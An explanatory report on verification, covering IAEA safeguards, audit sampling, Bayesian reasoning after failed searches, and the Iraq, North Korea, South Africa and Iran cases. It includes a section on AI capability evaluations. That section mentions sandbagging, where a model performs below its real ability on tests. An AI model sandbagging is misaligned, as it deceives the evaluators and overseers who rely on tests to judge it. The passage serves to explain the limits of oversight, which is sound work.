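# What verification can and cannot establish about undeclared programmes and hidden AI capabilities

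## Declarations, inspections and what a clean result means

Verification means checking whether a government, company or person is following a rule. It usually starts with a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it has and does. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons by treaty declare their uranium and plutonium and the plants that handle them, and taxpayers declare their income. Some governments have recently begun to require statements from companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

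Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they can see, count and measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, has the most developed system for this. The IAEA likens its nuclear accountancy to a bank audit. The inspector compares a plant's books with the state's reports, then confirms that the material is physically there. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. Seals and cameras give them a continuous record of the declared material between visits.

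All of this works on things the state has declared. It works much less well on things the state has left out.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. Suppose a taxpayer reports $80,000 in salary and $5,000 in rental income but leaves out $20,000 of interest from a foreign bank account. An auditor could trace each reported figure to a payslip or a lease and confirm that it is correct, but the return would still be incomplete.

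Something close to this happened in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people evade. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) compared audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013 with what taxpayers admitted later, after the government began pursuing offshore accounts and offered not to prosecute people who came forward. Auditors had examined the foreign-account reporting of 98 of these people and flagged fewer than five.

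That is not a reliable measure of how often an audit catches a hidden account. The sample is small, and people whom auditors did catch had less left to disclose later, so they tend to drop out of the group. But the full audit sample also suggests that audits miss offshore evasion. Close to 7% of its taxpayers in the top 0.01% of incomes later turned up on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the audits had suggested. The audits seem to have been good at finding simpler problems, such as unreported self-employment income and overstated deductions.

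The auditors mostly lacked a second record made by someone other than the taxpayer. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts only in 2014. The IRS has found that compliance is consistently higher where a third party also reports the income. Guyton and colleagues cite official estimates that people under-report about 1% of income subject to both withholding and thorough third-party reporting, compared with 17% of income subject to only some third-party reporting.

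The same limit applies to auditors of US listed companies. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that would include the omitted items. To look for sales missing from the books, for example, the auditor can sample shipping documents.

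### What can be missing

A party's declaration can leave out a whole site or project, one use of a declared site, or one property of a declared item. These omissions call for different kinds of checking.

Before inspectors can visit an undeclared site, they need some outside sign that it exists, such as a satellite image, a trade record or a tip. In Iraq, the standard example, a concealed nuclear programme came to light in 1991, although the IAEA had been inspecting the country's declared sites for years.

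When an inspected facility is put to an undeclared use, inspectors already have access to the building where it happens. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives the example of an operator who irradiates undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor and then removes it to obtain plutonium. An instrument that tracks the temperature and flow of the coolant shows how much power the reactor produced, which can reveal the undeclared irradiation. Swipes from walls and equipment can also pick up traces of undeclared material.

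An undisclosed property of a declared item poses a different problem, because the inspector may examine the item and still miss the property. The operator of a declared plant might have changed its design without reporting the change, or a developer might have declared an AI model without disclosing that it can do something dangerous. To find such a property, the inspector has to know what to test for, and the declaring party may itself be unaware of it.

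The IAEA has three separate objectives in states under its comprehensive agreements: to detect the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The wording of a clean result depends on how much of this work inspectors have finished. For 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61 others it reached that conclusion only about declared material. This was not an accusation, as the agency was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Both groups had accepted an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access.

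### Sampling from a list

Errors in a list are the easier problem, and inspectors can calculate their chance of finding them. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of false ones and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspector will accept. The detection probability, meaning the chance that a check finds a violation of a stated size if there is one, is 1 − β.

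If an operator declares 100 containers full but five are empty, checking 45 at random will find at least one empty container about 95% of the time. The inspector misses them only if all five are among the 55 unchecked containers, which has a probability of 55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96, or 4.6%. (The IAEA's approximate formula gives a sample of 46.) Inspectors often accept a lower probability of detection. The agency's common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which here would mean checking 5, 13 or 37 containers.

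The 95% depends on two assumptions. The first is that five containers are empty. If only one is, checking 45 finds it only 45% of the time. The IAEA therefore starts with the amount of material it is worried about and calculates the smallest number of containers a cheat would have to falsify to obtain that amount. The second assumption is that the inspector recognises a false item on checking it. If the measurement works only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the five drops to about 72%.

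Suppose there is also a 101st container, in a building the operator never mentioned. The inspector has no chance of selecting it, even by checking all 100 containers on the list. More sampling gives a better test of whether the declaration is correct, but not of whether it is complete.

### When a search finds nothing

To find the missing container, somebody has to search beyond the list. If the search finds nothing, how much should that reassure anyone? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Let p be the suspicion before the search, as a probability that the party is hiding something, and let d be the detection probability. After a search that finds nothing, the suspicion is

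p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If 20 of 100 similar countries have a hidden site, p is 20%. A search with d = 50% exposes ten of them. Of the 90 countries with a clean result, ten still have a hidden site, so the suspicion about any one of the 90 is about 11%. With d = 95%, the search exposes 19 and misses one, so the suspicion about each of the remaining 81 is about 1%. With d = 0, the search exposes none, and the suspicion stays at 20% however long the inspectors worked.

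The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 50% would be at 33% after the weaker search and about 5% after the stronger one. Two governments can therefore read the same clean report, accept the same estimate of d and reasonably disagree about whether to trust the country.

### False alarms

Real checks sometimes signal a violation where there is none, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. If 5% of 1,000 parties are in violation, a check with a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 compliant parties. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are real.

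Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, a typical setting in the IAEA's statistical tests, would make more than 80% of the alarms real if detection stayed at 90%, but detection usually falls. At a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, the recorded and measured stock never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap is larger than error would normally explain, often two or three standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the error). If the true loss equals three standard deviations, a threshold of two catches it about 84% of the time, and a threshold of three only about half the time.

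Inspectors have some reason to tolerate false alarms, provided they treat them as a reason to look again rather than as proof. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who wrongly suspects an error would ordinarily do more work and reach the right answer. A wrongly clean result doesn't prompt that extra work.

### Judging how good the search was

We can calculate d in the container example, but for a search beyond the list somebody has to estimate it, usually without good evidence. Inspectors can look back at hidden sites that were later discovered, but these were probably easier to find than the others, which nobody can count.

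The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how an estimate of d can go wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. Ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Two sonar searches of the ocean floor, in 2009 and 2010, also failed. French investigators then asked analysts to estimate where the wreck was likely to be, using everything known about the crash and the earlier failed searches.

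*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team represented the wreck's possible location by 75,000 points and applied Bayes' rule to each. They multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one. This shifted probability from well-searched places to the rest. The team notes that the chance of detection must often be a subjective estimate, because nobody has tested the sensors against the object in question.

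Searchers found the wreck of AF 447 in April 2011, after a week, in an area that ships had already covered when listening for its beacons. The beacons had probably failed. According to the *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the ships would very likely have heard them if they had been working. It recommends that the calculation allow for both failed beacons and working beacons that the ships did not hear.

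Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the wreck lies in a certain area, and that listening there would detect working beacons 95% of the time. If the beacons are certain to work, hearing nothing lowers the chance that the wreck is there to about 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the beacons are dead, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 12%. Listening again lowers it only to about 11%, because a dead beacon defeats both attempts. Two fully independent searches, each with a 95% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, would lower it to below 0.1%. For the same reason, ten inspections that all rely on the same seals or the same informant can provide little more evidence than one.

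So inspectors can show that a violation is improbable, but only relative to a particular search with a stated coverage and a believable d. In its glossary, the IAEA rules out "absolute assurance" and aims for credible assurance instead. It has also written that it cannot effectively address the completeness of a state's declarations without a high level of cooperation from that state.

### Training runs and the abilities of AI models

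The way developers make AI models creates a difficulty that containers of uranium don't pose. A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input such as a question to produce an output. The weights start out random. In a training run, the computer has the model guess the next word in a piece of text, compares the guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word a more likely guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

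The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each word fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 17 days. A developer can declare this total, and an inspector can at least ask whether it fits the chips and time available.

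The model's abilities are harder to declare. The developer chooses the training data and the design, which determines how many weights there are and how the computer combines them, but nobody programs the abilities directly. They emerge as training adjusts the weights, and they are spread across billions of unlabelled numbers that researchers cannot yet reliably interpret. Two models with the same design and the same FLOP can differ widely in ability if one was trained on far more computer code. To learn whether a model can find security flaws in software, someone has to test it on flawed software.

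Such a test is also a search, and its d is the chance that the testers would see the ability if the model had it. They may miss it because they phrase the task badly or don't give the model a tool it needs. The model may also perform below its real ability on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer's own tests can miss things for the same reasons, so a company could disclose everything it knows about a model and still file an incomplete declaration.

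## Iraq before 1991: inspected sites and a concealed nuclear programme

Iraq had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly and correctly confirmed that the nuclear material it had declared was still in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working towards a bomb, largely with uranium, equipment and buildings it had not declared.

The promise was part of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty requires every member except the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of reports, measurements and inspections. The agency's agreements with these states follow a model it published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains how the system worked and why it missed Iraq's programme.

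### How the inspections worked

The state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, describes the design of each facility that will hold any, and then reports changes in its stocks. Inspectors check the design against the building, since the layout determines where they need to measure material or install cameras.

Each facility has one or more accounting areas. After every stocktaking, the inspectors work out how much material in each area is unaccounted for:

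opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If an area starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If the stocktaking finds 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Reactor fuel comes in solid assemblies, so at a reactor they can mostly count items instead. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras.

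The IAEA expects inspectors to be able to detect the loss of a significant quantity, the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear weapon. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also sets a time limit for detection, based on how long a state would need to make the material usable in a weapon.

For uranium, both figures depend on enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share.

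| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The significant quantity also determines how many items inspectors must sample. If each of 100 containers should hold 2 kg of plutonium, a cheat would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors would need to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four.

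Carlson and colleagues note that accountancy cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year at a very large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the measurement uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Most visits are routine inspections. The agreement confines these to strategic points, which the state and the agency settle in advance, and limits their number. Ad hoc inspections are mainly for checking the initial report and material that crosses a border. If the agency considers the state's information and the routine inspections inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. It has to consult the state first.

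### Tuwaitha and the undeclared sites

Iraq's main declared site was Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. About twice a year, inspectors checked two research reactors there, one from the Soviet Union and one from France, and the reactors' fuel, which contained tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. (Israel had bombed a third, larger reactor at the site in 1981.) The inspectors had no routine access to most of the other buildings.

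In some of those buildings, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. Their most advanced method used large electromagnets, and the United States had used the same method in the Second World War. Each machine sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more sharply than the rest, so it can be collected separately. By 1990 Iraq was installing production machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning, and working on a weapon design.

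The scientists also misused declared equipment. They secretly irradiated uranium in the Soviet-built reactor and separated out the plutonium. They obtained only a few grams, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so even a system that fully met its detection goal could have missed this work.

Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel for a single bomb. In November, inspectors correctly found all the fuel in place, but their inspection could not show what Iraq intended to do with it before the next visit. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991, before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected.

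After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA extensive access throughout Iraq, but Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment programme. A defector and American intelligence then pointed the inspectors to specific sites. In late June 1991, a team at a military site near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away parts of the enrichment machines while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in early July. Later that month, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors condemned Iraq for breaking its safeguards agreement.

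Routine inspections had missed undeclared nuclear work in Romania as well as in Iraq. In 1992 the director general reported that Romania had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. The agency had learned this from the government that replaced Romania's communist regime.

### Law, technique and habit

The failure was partly due to the agreement itself. Inspectors at Tuwaitha could not freely enter the building next door. Iraq did not have to report imports of enrichment equipment or research that used no nuclear material, and it did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. But Iraq also broke the agreement, which required it to declare all its uranium.

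The IAEA could also have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site, though it had never done so. Carlson and colleagues point out that it lacked the "actionable, location-specific information" needed to choose one. The problem was partly technical, because the agency was not yet collecting environmental samples or satellite images to look for hidden plants. It also believed that a wholly separate programme would leave no signs that its inspectors could detect.

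Habit also played a part. Richard Hooper, who later managed the reforms, wrote for the IAEA (2003) that inspections had relied on the tacit assumption that a state's initial report was complete. Inspectors drew conclusions about each location separately, and nobody was responsible for assessing whether a country's nuclear activities made sense as a whole.

The agency's planners knew about this gap. The time limits in the table are based on the assumption that a state might already have a secret plant ready to process material removed from a declared site. The planners tried to detect such plants through their links to declared ones, such as missing fuel or unexplained material. They knew they would miss a programme without those links, and they expected other governments to notice it and tell the agency. According to Carlson and colleagues, the view at the time was that "inspectors roaming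 around in sovereign States" would be universally unacceptable.

The lack of information was probably the largest cause, and even foreign intelligence services had missed much of the magnet programme. But the agency had so little information partly because of habit. Its agreements did not stop it from reading technical journals, comparing reports across a whole country or testing surfaces in the buildings it already visited, and it later did all three without new legal powers.

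### The dispute over completeness

In September 1991 the IAEA's board asked the director general to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's declaration. It later made a similar demand of North Korea. Some governments, including Iran's, have disputed that INFCIRC/153 alone gives the IAEA any general authority to check completeness.

The IAEA bases its case on the word "all" in the agreement, which requires the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities and gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure that they apply. During the negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to material that the state had reported, but the others rejected the idea. The agreement also lets the board act if inspectors cannot verify that no material "required to be safeguarded" has been diverted, and this would include material that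 the state should have declared but did not.

The objectors can point to the next part of the same sentence, under which the exclusive purpose of safeguards is to verify that material "is not diverted" to weapons. On a narrow reading, a state can divert only material that was already in the safeguards system. But the IAEA's staff had noted during the negotiations that deliberately failing to report material might itself imply diversion.

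Twenty years of practice also support the objectors, and international law allows practice to be considered when interpreting a treaty. They regard the board's later decisions as weak precedents because some concerned a single country and others were chairman's summaries. Supporters of the agency reply that the agreements are substantively the same and that the board often acts through such summaries, even on questions as serious as non-compliance. In 1995 it used one to state that safeguards should be designed to verify both correctness and completeness.

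Critics also object that the IAEA would not have needed the Additional Protocol, the 1997 agreement that widened inspectors' access, if it already had the power to look for undeclared activity. The agency replies that it had the responsibility but few tools. Special inspections were available, but they were confrontational and rare, and the agency needed something it could use every year. Some critics accept that it may follow up signs of undeclared activity but deny that it may search for them. This would leave it dependent on whatever signs reached it.

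The wording and the negotiating record favour the IAEA's position. The agency has the authority to check whether a state's declaration is complete, although the objectors are right that the original agreement provides few means of doing so. The dispute matters most for states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol. If the narrow reading prevailed, such a state could refuse to answer questions about a suspected hidden site.

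### Sampling, outside information and the Additional Protocol

In February 1992 the board first reaffirmed that the IAEA's existing powers allowed special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if the agency had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activity. The board also asked states to provide the designs of new plants much earlier. In 1993 the agency started a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to finish within two years. It separated the changes that the agency could make immediately from those that needed new legal authority.

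Inspectors needed no new authority to take environmental samples at places they already visited. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. Handling nuclear material tends to scatter such particles, and they are hard to remove completely. If a building has supposedly held only natural uranium, a particle containing 30% uranium-235 needs an explanation. Similar tests at Tuwaitha in the 1980s might have picked up traces of the enrichment work, if particles had reached a building that inspectors could enter. Samples taken later in North Korea and Iran contradicted those states' declarations.

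The IAEA also began to collect information from sources other than the inspected state's reports. Hans Blix, then its director general, told the board in December 1991 that inspectors could not search a whole country without knowing where to look. He accepted that governments might pass on intelligence for their own purposes, but wanted the agency to examine it critically rather than refuse it. The agency now also uses trade journals, scientific papers, news reports and commercial satellite images. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 such images, verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

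Analysts compare all this with the state's account of its nuclear programme. Suppose a country's mines have produced 100 tonnes of uranium, but its plants have used 70 tonnes and its stores hold 10. They would ask what happened to the other 20. Hooper lists similar comparisons for imported equipment, closed plants and research plans. The analysts also consider every plausible way the country could obtain material for a weapon, and ask its government about serious inconsistencies.

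The board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear waste, all buildings on nuclear sites, and fuel-cycle research even where no nuclear material is involved. It must also report making or exporting sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit these places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

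Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to enter them the same day. The rules would have helped less with Tarmiya, because a government willing to conceal its uranium would presumably have left the plant out of the longer declaration too. The protocol would still have made the omission riskier, because Iraq would have had to keep its declarations about uranium, research and industry consistent, and supplier countries would have reported some of the equipment they sold to it. But someone would have had to notice an inconsistency and trace it to Tarmiya.

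### The broader conclusion

The IAEA draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" when it finds that all of a state's nuclear material, not only the declared part, remained in peaceful activities. It must first evaluate the state as a whole and find no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency looks for such indications in states without an Additional Protocol too, but has chosen not to draw the broader conclusion for them. Without the extra declarations and access that the protocol provides, it doesn't consider its search thorough enough to support a claim about all nuclear material there.

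The IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2024, a little over half of the 137 with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The EU (2026) told the board in June 2026 that the number for 2025 was again 75 and that evaluations were continuing for another 63.

The agency can stop drawing the broader conclusion for a state without suspecting that state of wrongdoing. In 2025 it was again unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The inspectors found nothing there to suggest a weapons effort.

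The broader conclusion also affects how closely inspectors watch declared material. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. Once the agency concludes that a country has no hidden plant, it can extend the time limit for detecting a loss of spent fuel from three months to a year. This saves money and rewards openness. But if the conclusion is wrong, the state has more time to extract plutonium at a hidden plant before inspectors notice that fuel is missing.

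### What a state could still hide

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and in 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements did not have one in force. For 31 of these states, the agency reached a conclusion only about declared material. For nearly all the others it reached no conclusion, because they used an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks for states with little or no nuclear material.

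Inspectors also depend on the state to let them in. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection demanded by the IAEA's board, and the agency could only report the refusal to the Security Council. Inspectors can lose the ability to verify even declared material. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), an IAEA board resolution on Iran, notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

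Some weapons work would be hard to find even with good access. Computer simulations and many tests of bomb components use no nuclear material, so they leave no uranium particles for inspectors to sample. A small enrichment plant is easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat.

Wide access and outside information can nevertheless produce a correct negative finding. By 2003 the agency had searched Iraq again under Security Council powers much stronger than those in the Additional Protocol. It reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, while acknowledging that it could not prove the programme's absence. Searches after the American-led invasion that year confirmed the agency's finding.

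## North Korea and Iran: measurements that contradicted a declaration

Iraq's hidden enrichment programme mostly used uranium and buildings that inspectors never saw, so inspectors could measure Iraq's declared fuel correctly and learn nothing about the hidden programme. North Korea took a bigger risk in 1992 by admitting that it had separated a little plutonium and letting inspectors take samples in the plant where it had done so, and the samples did not match its account.

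Nuclear work leaves physical traces, so inspectors can test a declaration by calculating what traces the declared history should have left and comparing them with what they find. If the two differ, the declaration is wrong or incomplete, even if every declared item is present and has the right weight.

### North Korea's declared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It sent the IAEA its initial report that May. Most of its nuclear work was at Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang where a small reactor had operated since 1986. Near the reactor was an unfinished reprocessing plant, six storeys high and 180 metres long, that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had used the plant only once, in 1990, to process some damaged fuel rods.

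Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimates that this would have involved about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods. Those 70 rods reportedly yielded about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, in other European countries and in the United States analysed the samples.

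### Dating the plutonium and matching it to the waste

The laboratories could estimate when North Korea had purified the plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is approximately

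2^(t/14.3) − 1,

which is 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, the residues in the glove boxes should have had a ratio of about 10% in 1992. According to Albright, the IAEA's results instead pointed to separate rounds of work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Imperfect purification can leave some americium behind and make plutonium look older than it is. It can't make plutonium look younger, so it would not explain the residues from 1991.

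The laboratories also checked whether the plutonium and the waste came from the same fuel. In a reactor, some uranium atoms absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239. Some of these atoms then absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel is in use. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reprocessing, so purified plutonium and traces in the waste should contain the same share of plutonium-240 if they come from the same fuel. The shares differed, which implied that the plant had also processed other fuel.

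The IAEA also calculated from the isotopes that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed. More irradiation produces more plutonium per tonne of fuel, so this too suggested that the declared total was too low.

North Korea replied that some of the waste came from a small experiment in 1975 that used fuel from a different reactor. It also argued that the IAEA had not properly allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies. But old waste in a tank would not explain the residues in the glove boxes, and North Korea provided few operating records to support its story.

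### Grams or kilograms

The laboratories could work with tiny samples because the ratio of one isotope to another does not depend on the quantity of material. A speck of plutonium from a 100-gram batch can have the same composition as one from a 10-kilogram batch. For the same reason, the samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the undeclared amount could be "grams or kilograms".

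Inspectors considered whether the extra plutonium came from the research reactor that North Korea had used in 1975, which would mean at most a few tens of grams, or from the newer reactor, which could mean several kilograms. American officials believed that the newer reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimates that North Korea could have removed at least half of the reactor's 50 tonnes of fuel in that time. At about 0.285 kg of plutonium per tonne, half the fuel would contain 7 kg and all of it 14 kg. He concludes that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

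The waste could have narrowed this range. Most of the radioactive by-products in spent fuel end up in the waste from reprocessing, so the total amount of waste would have indicated how much fuel the plant had processed. In the autumn of 1992, other governments gave the IAEA information about two suspected waste sites near the plant. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed that North Korea had covered one with earth and landscaped it. At the other, it had piled soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building. When IAEA officials visited the building in September, it appeared to have only one storey, and they had no equipment that could have detected a basement.

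The IAEA asked to return and take samples below ground. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. This was a stronger position than relying on American intelligence alone, because the samples came from North Korea's own plant and were harder to dismiss as hostile propaganda than the photographs were.

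On 9 February 1993 the director general formally requested a special inspection of both sites, and the board backed him on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance for denying access. It found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, but it did not find that any had been. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it would have taken effect.

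The IAEA could also estimate the total by measuring how much irradiation the reactor's fuel rods had received. North Korea claimed that almost all of the original fuel was still inside. If so, the rods would have had eight years of irradiation, whereas fuel loaded in 1989 would have had about five. But rods at the centre of a reactor receive several times as much irradiation as rods near the edge, so the inspectors needed to know where each rod had been. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It worked around the clock with a machine that Western intelligence had not known about. By 2 June inspectors could no longer select the rods they needed, and the fuel, though all still there, was much less useful as evidence. North Korea offered to let them sample rods from the storage pond. They declined, because a lightly irradiated rod could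 have been either a replacement or an original from the edge of the reactor.

### South Africa opens its records

A mismatch does not always mean that a government is lying. South Africa's figures did not add up in 1992 either, most likely because of poor bookkeeping.

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared a closed pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, which had made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. Inspectors added up all the uranium-235 that had entered the plant. The total should have equalled the amount in the enriched product plus the amount in the leftover depleted uranium, which contained a major part of it. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy and notes that the plant had not measured its depleted uranium carefully because the managers thought the material had little value.

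Small errors can matter a great deal in such a calculation. Suppose a plant produces 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and records its uranium-235 content as 0.30% when the true figure is 0.32%. The books will be wrong by 20 kg of uranium-235, close to the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity.

South Africa let the team visit every place it asked to see. It also handed over operating records, many dating back to the mid-1970s, although its agreement required it to keep records for only five years. The electricity records, which began in 1980, were particularly useful because enrichment takes a lot of power. A plant that had secretly made more enriched uranium would probably have used more electricity than its declared output needed.

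In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. It also reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, to test nuclear explosives. Inspectors had seen a metal building there and taken environmental samples.

Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how South Africa completed six devices and then dismantled them. The country had also dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests.

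The 1992 findings were still accurate in a narrow sense, though a reader could easily have taken the report to mean more than it did. South Africa had melted down the uranium from its weapons and returned it to the civil nuclear authority ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the material was on the declared list. The agreement did not require South Africa to provide a history of its weapons work, and the country had abandoned the shafts in 1977.

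By September 1993 the inspectors had gone through many thousands of records, and the discrepancy at the pilot plant was much smaller, but the IAEA wrote only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output matched the declaration. This caution was justified because South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents shortly before the announcement and had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in its experiments.

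Honest declarations often contain mistakes, and the IAEA had to correct several in South Africa's initial report. Inspectors can learn more from what happens after they point out a mismatch than from the mismatch itself. South Africa's discrepancy shrank as inspectors saw more records, while North Korea's remained after months of talks, and North Korea refused inspectors access to the places most likely to resolve it.

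### Uranium at undeclared places in Iran

The samples from North Korea came from a declared plant. In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium at places that should have had no nuclear material.

According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019, and Varamin and a place the agency calls "Marivan" in 2020. Iran had declared none of these sites, but it was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so inspectors could take environmental samples there. They also had outside help in deciding where to look. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister publicly described a building in Turquzabad as a secret nuclear warehouse.

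The samples from all three places contained man-made uranium particles. The share of uranium-235 in natural uranium is almost constant, so a particle with a different share must have come from nuclear processing. A particle's chemical form can also show that it was processed. The IAEA collected this evidence itself, so it did not need to trust Israel's account of what had happened at Turquzabad.

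Iran suggested that a third party might have contaminated the sites as sabotage. For Marivan, it pointed to a mine and laboratory that another country had operated there decades earlier. In 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible source of the particles at Marivan but kept its wider suspicions about the site.

In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi said that Iran had repeatedly either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He said Iran had also tried to clean up the sites, which made them harder to investigate. The agency concluded that the three sites, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared "structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

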